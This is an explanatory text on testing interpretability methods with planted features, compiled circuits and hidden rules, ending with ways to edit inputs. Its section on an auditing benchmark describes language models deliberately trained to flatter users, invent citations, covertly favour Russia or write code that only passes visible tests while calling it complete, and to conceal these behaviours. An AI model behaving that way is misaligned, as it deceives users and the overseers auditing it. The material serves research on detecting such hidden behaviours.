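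1. Keep each label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise. A network that relies on the original content of the pictures now has an expected accuracy of at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*). With *r* = 0.5, it can only guess.
2. Insert a feature that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every picture now labelled positive.
3. Train a network and test it on new pictures modified in the same way. If its accuracy is reliably above the limit from step 1, it must be using the inserted feature.
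4. Calculate what share of the total attribution, ignoring signs, falls on the region that the insertion can alter.

In the X-ray example, the engineer would shuffle the labels, then put the watermark on 95% of the X-rays now labelled "cancer" and 5% of the others. Tumours would no longer predict the label, so a network that reaches 94% accuracy must be using the watermark. Guessing would get 150 or more of 200 test pictures right less than once in a billion attempts, so luck is not a realistic explanation.

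Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on photographs of easily confused birds, such as the common tern and Forster's tern, with randomly assigned labels. The inserted feature was a watermark, blurring, pixel noise or a change in brightness or hue. For the about 70 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy, nearly all the attribution should have fallen in the altered region, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the picture, compared with about 40% for a random map. Its success depended strongly on the kind of feature.

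The maps generally showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This matters because a network can label a picture negative because the watermark is missing from its usual corner, and a faithful map should then mark that corner. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier tests, including Yang and Kim's, for overlooking this possibility, which risks rejecting correct maps.

Requiring all the attribution to fall inside the region is safer for some features than for others. A network might detect a brightened patch by comparing it with its surroundings, so the surroundings would also contribute. This is less of a concern for a watermark with a distinctive pattern.

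The researchers also gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews and changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. The researchers then examined its attention weights, which set how much each word counts when the network combines the words. People sometimes read these weights as an explanation, but here the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, which gave little sign that the predictions depended entirely on them.

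Sarpong and Commey describe a similar protocol for text, in which researchers plant known words, verify that the model uses them, and test whether an explanation method ranks them near the top. They note that passages people have marked as evidence cannot replace this test.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone uses an explanation method on a real model. For the butterfly photograph, this would mean training a similar network on data in which only the leaf predicts the label, then checking whether the method marks the leaf. If the method does not, a dark leaf on the original network's map is weak evidence that the network ignores leaves.

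### Varying how much the network relies on the feature

Real networks often rely on a shortcut only partly, so newer tests plant one at several strengths. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set. To check that the network relied on the patch, the researchers put the same patch on test pictures of ships. As the patch became more common in training, accuracy fell on patched ships and on dogs without the patch. The patch may hide part of a ship, but that alone would not explain why accuracy fell as more dogs were patched. The share of the most salient 10% of pixels that fell inside the patch also grew.

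*Hide and Seek* (2026) tests whether explanation methods give less credit to the real concepts in a picture as a network relies more on a shortcut. A good method should do this, and the network's accuracy on clean pictures should fall at the same time. For the paper's own method, the credit given to real concepts and the clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 on one dataset and 0.82 on another. None of three variants of a rival method tracked the change reliably on both datasets. A high correlation shows that a method follows the trend across networks, but individual explanations could still be wrong.

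*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted shortcuts in classifiers that use both an image and a text, and kept only the cases in which the classifier verifiably followed the shortcut. A marker in images of digits raised the image's average share of attribution from 39.6% to 74.9%. A line of text naming a site raised the text's share from 41.2% to 72.9%. Both shifts are in the right direction, but because the paper excluded all other cases, they don't show how often the attribution method would wrongly flag a classifier that was exposed to a shortcut but didn't use it.

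### Cutting off part of the picture

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele change the network rather than the data, so that some image regions cannot affect a given output. Their test, DiFull, takes four pictures that a classifier recognises with at least 99% confidence and arranges them in a two-by-two grid. The network processes each picture separately and has a separate classification head for each, the final part that turns activations into scores. The score for the top-left picture therefore depends only on that picture, so attributing any of it to the other three is an error in the explanation, whatever the network has learned.

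When an ordinary network sees a whole grid containing two breeds of dog, features of one dog may raise the score for the other breed, so a map that marks both dogs may be right. DiFull removes this possibility. The researchers also put pictures of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners, to catch methods that mark anything typical of the class whether or not the network uses it.

GradCAM failed this test by marking both corners. Suppose one channel in the last layer detects dogs and has an activation of 4 in the top-left and bottom-right cells and 0 in the other two. The top-left score depends on the channel only in the top-left cell, so the gradients in the four cells are 1, 0, 0 and 0. GradCAM averages these into a weight of 0.25 and multiplies the channel's activation in every cell by that weight. Both dogs get a value of 1, although only one can affect the score. LayerCAM,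 a variant that multiplies each activation by its own gradient, gives 4 to the top-left dog and 0 to the other.

This proves that GradCAM can give a faulty explanation, but this may not happen in every network. Many classifiers average the last layer's activity over all positions before computing their scores. The gradient is then the same at every position, so GradCAM loses no information by averaging it.

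The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all scored nearly perfectly because the gradient for a disconnected region is always zero. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods divide credit among connected regions. When the network could use the whole grid, the gradient-based maps at the input were noisy, and positive attributions fell outside the expected cell almost as often as inside it. RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records the score, located the right cell well for about half the pictures and gave noisy maps for the rest. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull cannot test whether attributions within the connected cell are correct.

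### Planted bugs and the people who looked for them

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in the training data, the model's weights and the test inputs. For the weights, they used the randomisation test described earlier.

In one of the data faults, every bird in the training set appeared against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the association. The researchers compared the maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background. Thirteen methods had structural similarity (SSIM) scores between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.1. All the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98 against a second reference, which weighted the ideal map by the method's own map of the empty background.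 The researchers concluded that the methods could reveal this fault. But the second reference is lenient, since a method that marked the wrong part of the background would still resemble its own map of the empty background.

Zhou and colleagues disputed the ideal map. They trained a network on the same data and found that it was also accurate when shown only the animals. A network that succeeds on empty backgrounds can use the background, but it may still use the animal when both are present. A map that marks both might therefore be correct. Shuffling the labels first would have ruled this out, because the animals would no longer have helped predict them.

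For the other data fault, the researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared this network's map for a mislabelled picture with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, so the maps were of little use for finding wrong labels. The maps can still be accurate, because a saliency map shows only where the evidence is, and a network that has learned to label a certain dog a bird may still be relying on the part of the picture that shows the dog.

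The test inputs were pictures of clothing, given to networks trained on other things. Integrated gradients maps from a network trained on handwritten digits looked much like those from a network trained on clothing, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.69, although the pixel rankings were uncorrelated.

The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% had some experience of machine learning. They saw photographs, the predicted breeds and maps made with the gradient, SmoothGrad or integrated gradients, and rated how willing they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

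| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained with a fixed background for each breed | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Participants clearly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, but they overwhelmingly cited its wrong predictions as the reason. The same was true of a classifier with a randomised top layer. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people relied mainly on predictions rather than attributions.

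The classifier that relied on backgrounds is a partial exception. The researchers also tested it on pictures with the planted backgrounds, where its predictions would have made the flaw less obvious. Most participants said the map did not highlight what they expected, and two of the three median ratings fell to 2. But the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the classifier. The researchers add that most people can recognise a wrongly named dog. Users might depend more on the maps in a task where they cannot judge the predictions themselves.

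### When nobody has named the feature

In all these tests the researchers knew what to look for, unlike an engineer with an unfamiliar model. The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues addressed this by comparing participants who had been warned about possible spurious signals with participants who had not. Besides SmoothGrad, it tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a model's output responds to a concept that the user defines in advance, and influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

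| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the warned participants who used TCAV rejected the faulty model. The warning also lowered the median rating of the normal model from 4 to 3, both for participants who used TCAV and for those who saw only predictions, so part of its effect may have been to make participants more suspicious in general.

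The results were poor partly because someone who doesn't know about a hospital tag may examine only X-rays without one, and a faithful map cannot highlight a tag that isn't there. The researchers therefore advise making maps for pictures that contain the suspected signal, and for the category associated with it. This helps confirm a signal only if someone already suspects it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score that is comparable across all types of explanation and concludes, more optimistically, that some types may be effective even when the signal is unknown. The two findings are compatible, since explanations of faulty and normal models may differ in ways that a statistical measure detects but a person would miss.

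Recent work automates more of the search for shortcuts. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides pictures into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to each model, and uses statistical tests to compare the rankings of three models across a whole dataset. Nobody has to define the suspicious feature beforehand. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the stretches of sound that explain a classifier's decisions, have audio-language models describe them, and use a language model to list the concepts that recur. A person then reviews the list. If "wind noise" kept appearing for a boat-engine classifier, the reviewer could test that feature, for example by adding wind to recordings without boats and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes.

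## Language models trained to follow a known rule

When researchers plant a watermark in a picture, they know where it is, so they can check whether a map marks the right pixels. People who audit a language model usually want to know the rule it uses to turn a text into an answer, which is less visible than a watermark. Researchers can also know this rule if they write it directly into a network's weights or train a network until it follows the rule.

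### Compiling a program into a transformer

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, present a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, without any training. The programs are in RASP, a language whose two kinds of instruction correspond to the two kinds of layer in a transformer. Some instructions change the value at each position of the text separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Others select certain positions and average their values, as an attention layer does. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

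1. Mark each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 if it is not.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average the marks over the selected positions.

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network has 14 activations at each position. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction, so a researcher can look up where the network computes the mark and the fraction. A probe trained to detect "x" will succeed on the first activations, because they already record which token is present, but the network computes its own mark only in a later layer. A claim that the network computes the mark at the start would therefore be false, and researchers can prove that for this network.

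Compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and each variable has its own activations, whereas real networks seem to pack many features into the same activations. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks only because of their tidy layout. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing their activations into fewer dimensions. A compressed network for sorting numbers still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original. It seemed to store each number's target position as a single quantity, whereas the original used a separate slot for each position. The program then no longer described the network exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as "a minimum bar" for a method.

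### Training a network to copy a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the known program but sets the weights by training. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified circuit that researchers had proposed for the language model GPT-2.

The researchers first assign each step of the program to a component of the new network. During training, they swap values between two inputs. In the example above, they might run the program on "xacx" but replace its marks with those from "aaca". Those marks are all 0, so the program outputs 0 at every position. If they make the same swap in the component assigned to the marks, the network should also output 0 at every position.

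An earlier training method stopped there, which left a loophole. Components with no assigned step could still influence the answer, so the network could pass every swap while doing part of the work elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues close it with a third term:

training loss = error on ordinary inputs + error after swapping an assigned component + *w* × error after swapping an unassigned component

The weight *w* was between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In the last term, the correct output is the original one, because swapping a component outside the circuit should change nothing. The 16 main models were trained until they gave the correct output after every swap of both kinds on held-out inputs. Their weight distribution looked much like that of ordinarily trained networks.

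When the researchers replaced components' outputs with zeros, some components outside the circuit affected the answer. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely accurate, although many researchers consider zeros an unreliable replacement.

On this collection, ACDC, which looks for circuits by intervening on activations, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which relies on gradients. The two had seemed about equally good on circuits that people had worked out by hand. However, Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until every swap succeeded. Some gradient-based methods may have performed worse as a result. The small gradients also weaken their argument that a method which fails on these simple networks will fail on large language models, since the failure could come from the way they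 trained the circuit into the network.

### Hidden rules for buying a car

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules in an existing language model, Gemma-2-2B, by fine-tuning it (training it further on new examples). Each of their 720 models answers a yes-or-no question about a case described by ten named fields. In one scenario, the question is whether to buy a car. The hidden rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of the fields and ignores the others. A two-field rule might be to buy a red car if it has more than 200 horsepower and a blue car if it has 200 or less, whatever its brand or year.

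The researchers kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95% of validation cases. They trained some models to add a true reason to their answers ("yes, because the car is red and has more than 200 horsepower"), some to add a false reason that names only irrelevant fields, such as brand and year, and some to answer without a reason. These differences matter because an auditor may be able to learn the rule just by asking the model, in which case a tool that leads to the right rule may have revealed nothing new.

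For each model, the test went as follows:

1. Pick ten cases at random from a set of 100 and record the model's decisions.
2. Run one tool on the same ten cases.
3. Give the cases, the decisions and the tool's output to GPT-5.1, which states a rule.
4. Have GPT-4.1 apply that rule to the other 90 cases, and count how often the result matches the model's decision.

The tools included the plain gradient and relevance patching (RelP), which the paper groups with it. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, to see which words they favour. Circuit tracing draws a diagram of the internal features that contributed to the answer. One agent had no tool but saw how the model continued its answer after the word "because". The average accuracies, in percent, were:

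| Information besides the ten decisions | Models giving no reason | Models giving true reasons | Models giving false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
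| None, but a program searches for decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. When the models gave true reasons, asking them worked best. When they gave false reasons or none, the two gradient-based tools added about 3 to 5 points, while the logit lens, SAEs and circuit tracing did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues say the other tools stayed within about one point of the baseline, but circuit tracing fell 1.7 and 2.3 points below it in two of the three columns.

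The gains shrink when the rule is complicated. Four two-valued fields have 16 combinations, and ten examples can cover at most ten of them. On these rules, every agent in the main comparison scored between 56% and 61%. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's advantage over no tool grew to about 10 points for models that gave no reason or a false one.

The paper includes a limit on how much a tool can help:

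gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ × *I*)

Here *I* is the information that the tool adds about the model's decision, beyond the ten examples, the stated reason and the new case. A gain of 5 points requires at least 0.005 nats of new information, since √(½ × 0.005) = 0.05. But this limit applies to the best possible predictor, which GPT-5.1 is not. The program in the last row of the table did about as well as the agent with the gradient, without access to the model's internals. It assumes that the rule is a decision tree and takes a vote among trees that fit the ten examples. So part of a tool's gain could come from helping the agent use the examples better.

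The gradient-based tools did help the agent identify which fields a rule used. Zhong and colleagues compared the fields in each stated rule with the true ones, using a score that penalises both missing and extra fields. For models that gave no reason, the agent scored 78.4% with RelP, 73.6% with the gradient and 68.0% with the tree-searching program, against 61.6% with no tool. Knowing the right fields improved accuracy less than one might expect, because the agent still had to find the thresholds.

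### Which fields are present and which ones decide

To explain the failures, Zhong and colleagues turned each tool's output into a score for each of five two-valued fields in 80 car-purchase models, then asked what made the scores vary. A tool that tracks the decision should give "colour" a high score in models that use colour and a low score in models that ignore it, while a tool that tracks only the contents of the description should give it much the same score in both.

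For RelP, the identity of the field explained about 3% of the variation, and whether the rule used the field explained another 56%. For the plain gradient, the figures were 5% and 19%. For the logit lens, they were 47% and 2%. The lens had mostly detected that the text mentioned a certain field, which, as with a probe, doesn't show that the model used it.

This account fits the logit lens best. When the researchers ranked SAE features by gradient, neither the field's identity nor its role in the rule explained more than 1% of the variation. The analysis also depends on how they obtained the scores. For the logit lens, they used the score of the field's own name, which is likely to be high whenever the name appears in the text. Another way of reading the same activations might have done better.

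The models may also have contributed to the problem. In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 80 of the car-purchase models that gave no reason. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour, named after the animals that biologists study in place of humans.) Fine-tuning had damaged the models' general abilities. They scored 86% as high as the original Gemma model on a test of chat quality, and a judge model could easily tell their step-by-step reasoning from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained the models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. This restored much of the lost ability.

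The logit lens improved most at recovering the rule where general knowledge and chat quality improved most. Changes in the general scores explained about a quarter of the variation in the lens's improvement. This suggests that the logit lens's result in *Pando* depends partly on how the researchers trained the models, but it doesn't show that the lens works well on undamaged models.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

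*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) plants behaviours closer to those that safety auditors worry about than a rule for buying cars, which is easy to state and score. One makes the model subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others make it flatter users, invent citations about AI safety, or write code that passes only the visible tests and present it as a full solution. The benchmark has four versions of each of 14 behaviours, for a total of 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B.

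The versions differ in how the researchers trained the behaviour in and in how they trained the model to hide it. They trained half of the models on chat transcripts in which the assistant shows the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe tests in which an assistant had shown it. These models often admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further. For some, they used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on replies from which they had removed the admission. For others, they used KTO, which also trains the model away from the replies that contained the admission.

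An investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, then chatted with each model and could use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and a run was a success if any guess was right. The average success rates included these:

| Investigator's extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
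| Forcing the first words of a reply, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| No extra tool (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Among those that do, the strongest were activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about a model's activations, and another form of steering. The logit lens and SAEs added little on average, though SAEs helped with some behaviours. In one version of a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features.

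Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to misconduct they had not committed, which sent the investigator after false leads. In other cases, the tool's output was relevant but the investigator could not use it. For the model that wrote code to fit the tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. A low success rate can therefore reflect the investigator's limitations as well as the tool's.

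The scores are hit rates. A run with one right guess and nine wrong ones counts as a full success, so the ranking doesn't measure how often a tool would report a hidden rule in a model that has none.

The way the behaviour was trained in mattered about as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, investigators succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and SFT, but in only 22.2% on models trained with transcripts and KTO. No tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points on the transcript-trained models. Text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the document-trained models, probably in part because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce them when continuing raw text. That result is weak evidence of how well text completion would work on a model that acquired an unwanted behaviour without being trained on a description of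 it.

### Checking that the plant took

All these results depend on the assumption that the models have the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model in 50 scenarios designed to elicit its behaviour, and every model showed it more strongly than the original Llama did. But a model can do that and still show the behaviour only occasionally.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, set a stricter standard. They wanted to test a new auditing method, which trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour and measures how quickly the model picks it up. To have a clean test, they first screened 13 *AuditBench* models based on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. They registered two criteria in advance:

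1. On prompts that should trigger the behaviour, the model must show it in more than 50% of its replies.
2. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference between this rate and that of the unmodified Qwen3-14B must be above 20 percentage points.

The second criterion excludes behaviours that the original model already has. A model that flatters users in 90% of its replies would fail if the original did so in 80%. The criterion also excludes differences that the data do not establish firmly. If the rates are 60% and 30%, with 100 replies from each model, the interval for the difference runs from about 17 to 43 points, so the model fails. With 400 replies from each, the interval narrows to about 23 to 37 points, and the model passes.

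Seven of the 13 models met both criteria, including those trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, invent citations or write code to fit the tests. The six that failed included those trained for flattery, deference to users and loyalty to Russia. If a tool finds nothing unusual in one of these six, it may be correct, so the result should not count as a miss. Suppose a tool finds the planted behaviour in six of the seven models that passed and in none of the others. Its hit rate is 46% across all 13 models, but 86% across the seven that clearly have the behaviour.

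However, a model that fails the check may still have the behaviour. The trigger prompts may have been poorly chosen, or the behaviour may be too subtle to appear in half of the replies, as one might expect of a "subtle" loyalty. The six models are best left out of the score, because counting them as either successes or failures for the tool would be unjustified.

The same problem can make a tool look better than it is. A tool that picks up traces of the training data may report the intended behaviour even in a model that rarely shows it. *AuditBench* would count this as a success, although the report would be false as a claim about what the model does.

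The check covered only the Qwen models, so it does not show how many of the Llama models behind the published ranking would pass. The seven Qwen models that passed were trained with transcripts and KTO, and the Llama models trained that way were the hardest to audit. Applying the two criteria to those Llama models would show whether they were hard to audit partly because the rule was weakly planted.

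When a planted rule has a condition, a high rate of the planted behavior on trigger prompts is not enough to show that a model follows the rule. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to recommend low doses for Asian patients. A model that recommended low doses for everyone would also score highly on descriptions of Asian patients. The researchers therefore also measured how often each model recommended low doses for matching descriptions that did not mention race, and accepted the model only if that rate was low.

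### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Even when a model has learned the rule it was trained to follow, the resulting behaviour may differ from one that develops in ordinary training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. They ran both versions on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens. When they translated this difference into words, it often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the top words included "Culinary". Adding the difference to a fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary questions made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

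An investigator with this information identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. The best investigator that could only chat with the models managed 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. The researchers found little or no such trace in models that had undergone broad chat training, which suggests that narrow training is the cause. The examples in a narrow training set share a topic, so a model can reduce its error by always representing that topic. Consistent with this, when the researchers removed the difference from the activations, the models did worse on their training data. Two of the three models they tested also did better on ordinary text.

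Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. When unrelated text made up half the training data, investigators no longer reliably identified the topic, though some models also learned the planted facts less well.

A weaker trace could mean a weaker behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues therefore adjusted the training so that models with the same planted quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts, planted in 61 models using seven training methods. The models still differed widely in how easily tools could read the quirk, and the ranking of the training methods changed from one quirk to another. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so chance in training does not explain the variation.

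A quirk was harder to find when it was worked into the data for a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might arise in practice. It was also harder to find when planted by distillation, in which a clean model learns the quirk from the replies of a model that already has it. Activation oracles led to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases for the directly trained models and 16.3% for the distilled ones. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two and about equally easy in four. This conflicts with the advice of Minder and colleagues to mix in as much unrelated data as possible.

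Narrow fine-tuning thus often makes planted behaviours unusually easy to find, especially for tools that compare a model with its original version. But careless planting can also make a behaviour harder to find, so the results cannot be corrected by a fixed amount. When Wang and colleagues analysed 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their original abilities. Among their own medical models, those with the racial bias revealed more when they had kept more of their medical accuracy, but those with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their chat quality.

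Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the damage by blending the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

blended weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × fine-tuned weights

In a model trained to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, lowering *q* from 1 to 0.8 left the planted bias as strong as before, while the model's medical accuracy and reasoning style moved back towards those of the original model. At 0.6 and below, the bias became too weak to pass the researchers' check. Lowering *q* can therefore remove some side effects of planting a bias with almost no loss in its strength, but researchers have to test afterwards that the bias is still present.

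## Checking an explanation by editing the input

An explanation that names a cause implies a prediction. If the leaf raised the network's score for "cabbage butterfly", the score should fall when someone removes the leaf from the photograph. If the score stays the same, either the explanation is wrong or something else in the picture can keep the score up without the leaf. This test needs no planted feature or rule, so researchers can apply it to unmodified models. But it is hard to remove the leaf without changing anything else that affects the network.

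### Deleting the parts with the highest scores

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, used this idea to compare saliency maps. Their procedure ranks small squares of a picture by their scores on the map. Starting with the highest, it fills the squares with random colours one at a time and runs the network again after each. A map's result is the average drop in the network's score *f*, called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

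AOPC = average over pictures of [1/(*L* + 1)] × Σ (*f*(original) − *f*(picture after *k* squares)), with *k* running from 0 to *L*

Suppose the classifier gives the butterfly photograph a score of 0.9, which falls to 0.5 after the map's top square is changed and to 0.3 after the second is changed too. The drops from the original score are 0 before any change, then 0.4 and 0.6, for an average of 0.33. If changing another map's top two squares lowers the score only to 0.8 and then 0.7, its average is 0.1, so the first map does better on the test. Samek and colleagues compared each method with a random order of squares on three collections of photographs. LRP did best on all three. Gradient maps did worse than the random order on one collection, whose pictures came from a different source than the classifier's training data.

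As with the scrambled leaf, part of a drop may come from the picture being unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, and the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary pictures fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels was therefore enough to classify most of the pictures, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the damage being unfamiliar.

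The way a test removes words or pixels also affects which explanation method does best. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared three attribution methods on film reviews and found that each did best when the test changed the text the same way the method did. Each test therefore partly measured how closely a method resembled the test. The method that scores a word by deleting it did best when the test deleted words. The method that averages over likely substitutes did best when the test inserted likely substitutes, and the method that hides the rest of the sentence behind padding did best when the test used padding.

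### Retraining on the damaged pictures

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". The researcher makes a saliency map for every picture in the training and test sets and replaces the highest-scored pixels with the average colour. A new network then trains from scratch on the damaged pictures, so the test pictures are now familiar to it. If its accuracy is still low, the missing pixels contained information that the rest of the picture could not replace. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and level of damage.

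The gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than choosing pixels to remove at random. Two other methods did far better than random. One squares the gradient maps of noisy copies of the input before averaging them, and the other takes the variance of the maps.

A drawback of retraining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that it tests a different network from the one whose explanation is in question. Suppose the original network recognises the butterfly by its wings alone, and a faithful map marks only the wings. If leaves also predict the label, a new network trained on wingless pictures can learn to use the leaves. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so the faithful map scores poorly. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing with several different amounts of the picture removed, since accuracy should drop sharply once no features that predict the label remain.

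An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows how far the original and retrained models can differ. It has 16 features, which all share some common noise, and only four of them carry a signal about the label. Removing the other 12 quickly hurt the original linear model but not a retrained one. It follows from their formula that the original model uses those 12 features to subtract the noise from the other four. Hooker and colleagues took this result as proof that testing without retraining is misleading, but an explanation that gave the 12 features credit would be faithful to the original model.

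Retraining doesn't remove every artefact either. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using an explanation to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels but 28% when they removed a single random rectangle, probably because neighbouring pixels can make up for scattered losses. Blurring a saliency map makes the removed areas more compact, and it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring cannot add information about the network, so a better result doesn't by itself show that a map is more faithful. The two squared methods may have succeeded for a similar reason, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that they tended to remove whole objects.

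### What is wrong with an unfamiliar input

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to the way Hooker and colleagues describe the problem. They argue that a given trained model's output clearly changed because someone replaced part of the input and this model responds to the replacement in this way. In their view, asking what would have happened if the damaged input had been familiar means asking about a different model.

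People expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from its data, but an explanation made by editing the input may not. Suppose a model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher measures each word's importance by how much the positive score drops when the word is replaced with a "mask" token that never occurred in training. The model gives "delightful" a positive score of 0.95. Its score for the mask depends largely on its random starting weights. If that score is 0.9, "delightful" gets an importance of 0.05. If it is 0.2, the importance is 0.75. Both are correct measurements, but the difference between them has nothing to do with what the model learned about the word.

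Their remedy is to include inputs with randomly removed words in the model's training from the start. On six text-classification tasks, this lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points but raised accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points. Unlike ROAR, it lets researchers test explanations of the same model that people will use. However, it does not help with a model that someone else has already trained.

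### Replacing words so that the text stays natural

The other option is to leave the model alone and make better edits. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, do this with a second language model, the editor, which they train to fill gaps in a text so that it fits a given label. The test has four steps:

1. An attribution method ranks the words of a review by their importance to the model's answer, such as "positive".
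2. The researchers blank out the top 10%.
3. The editor fills the gaps with words that suit the opposite answer.
4. If the model's answer doesn't change, they blank out another 10% and try again, up to 50%.

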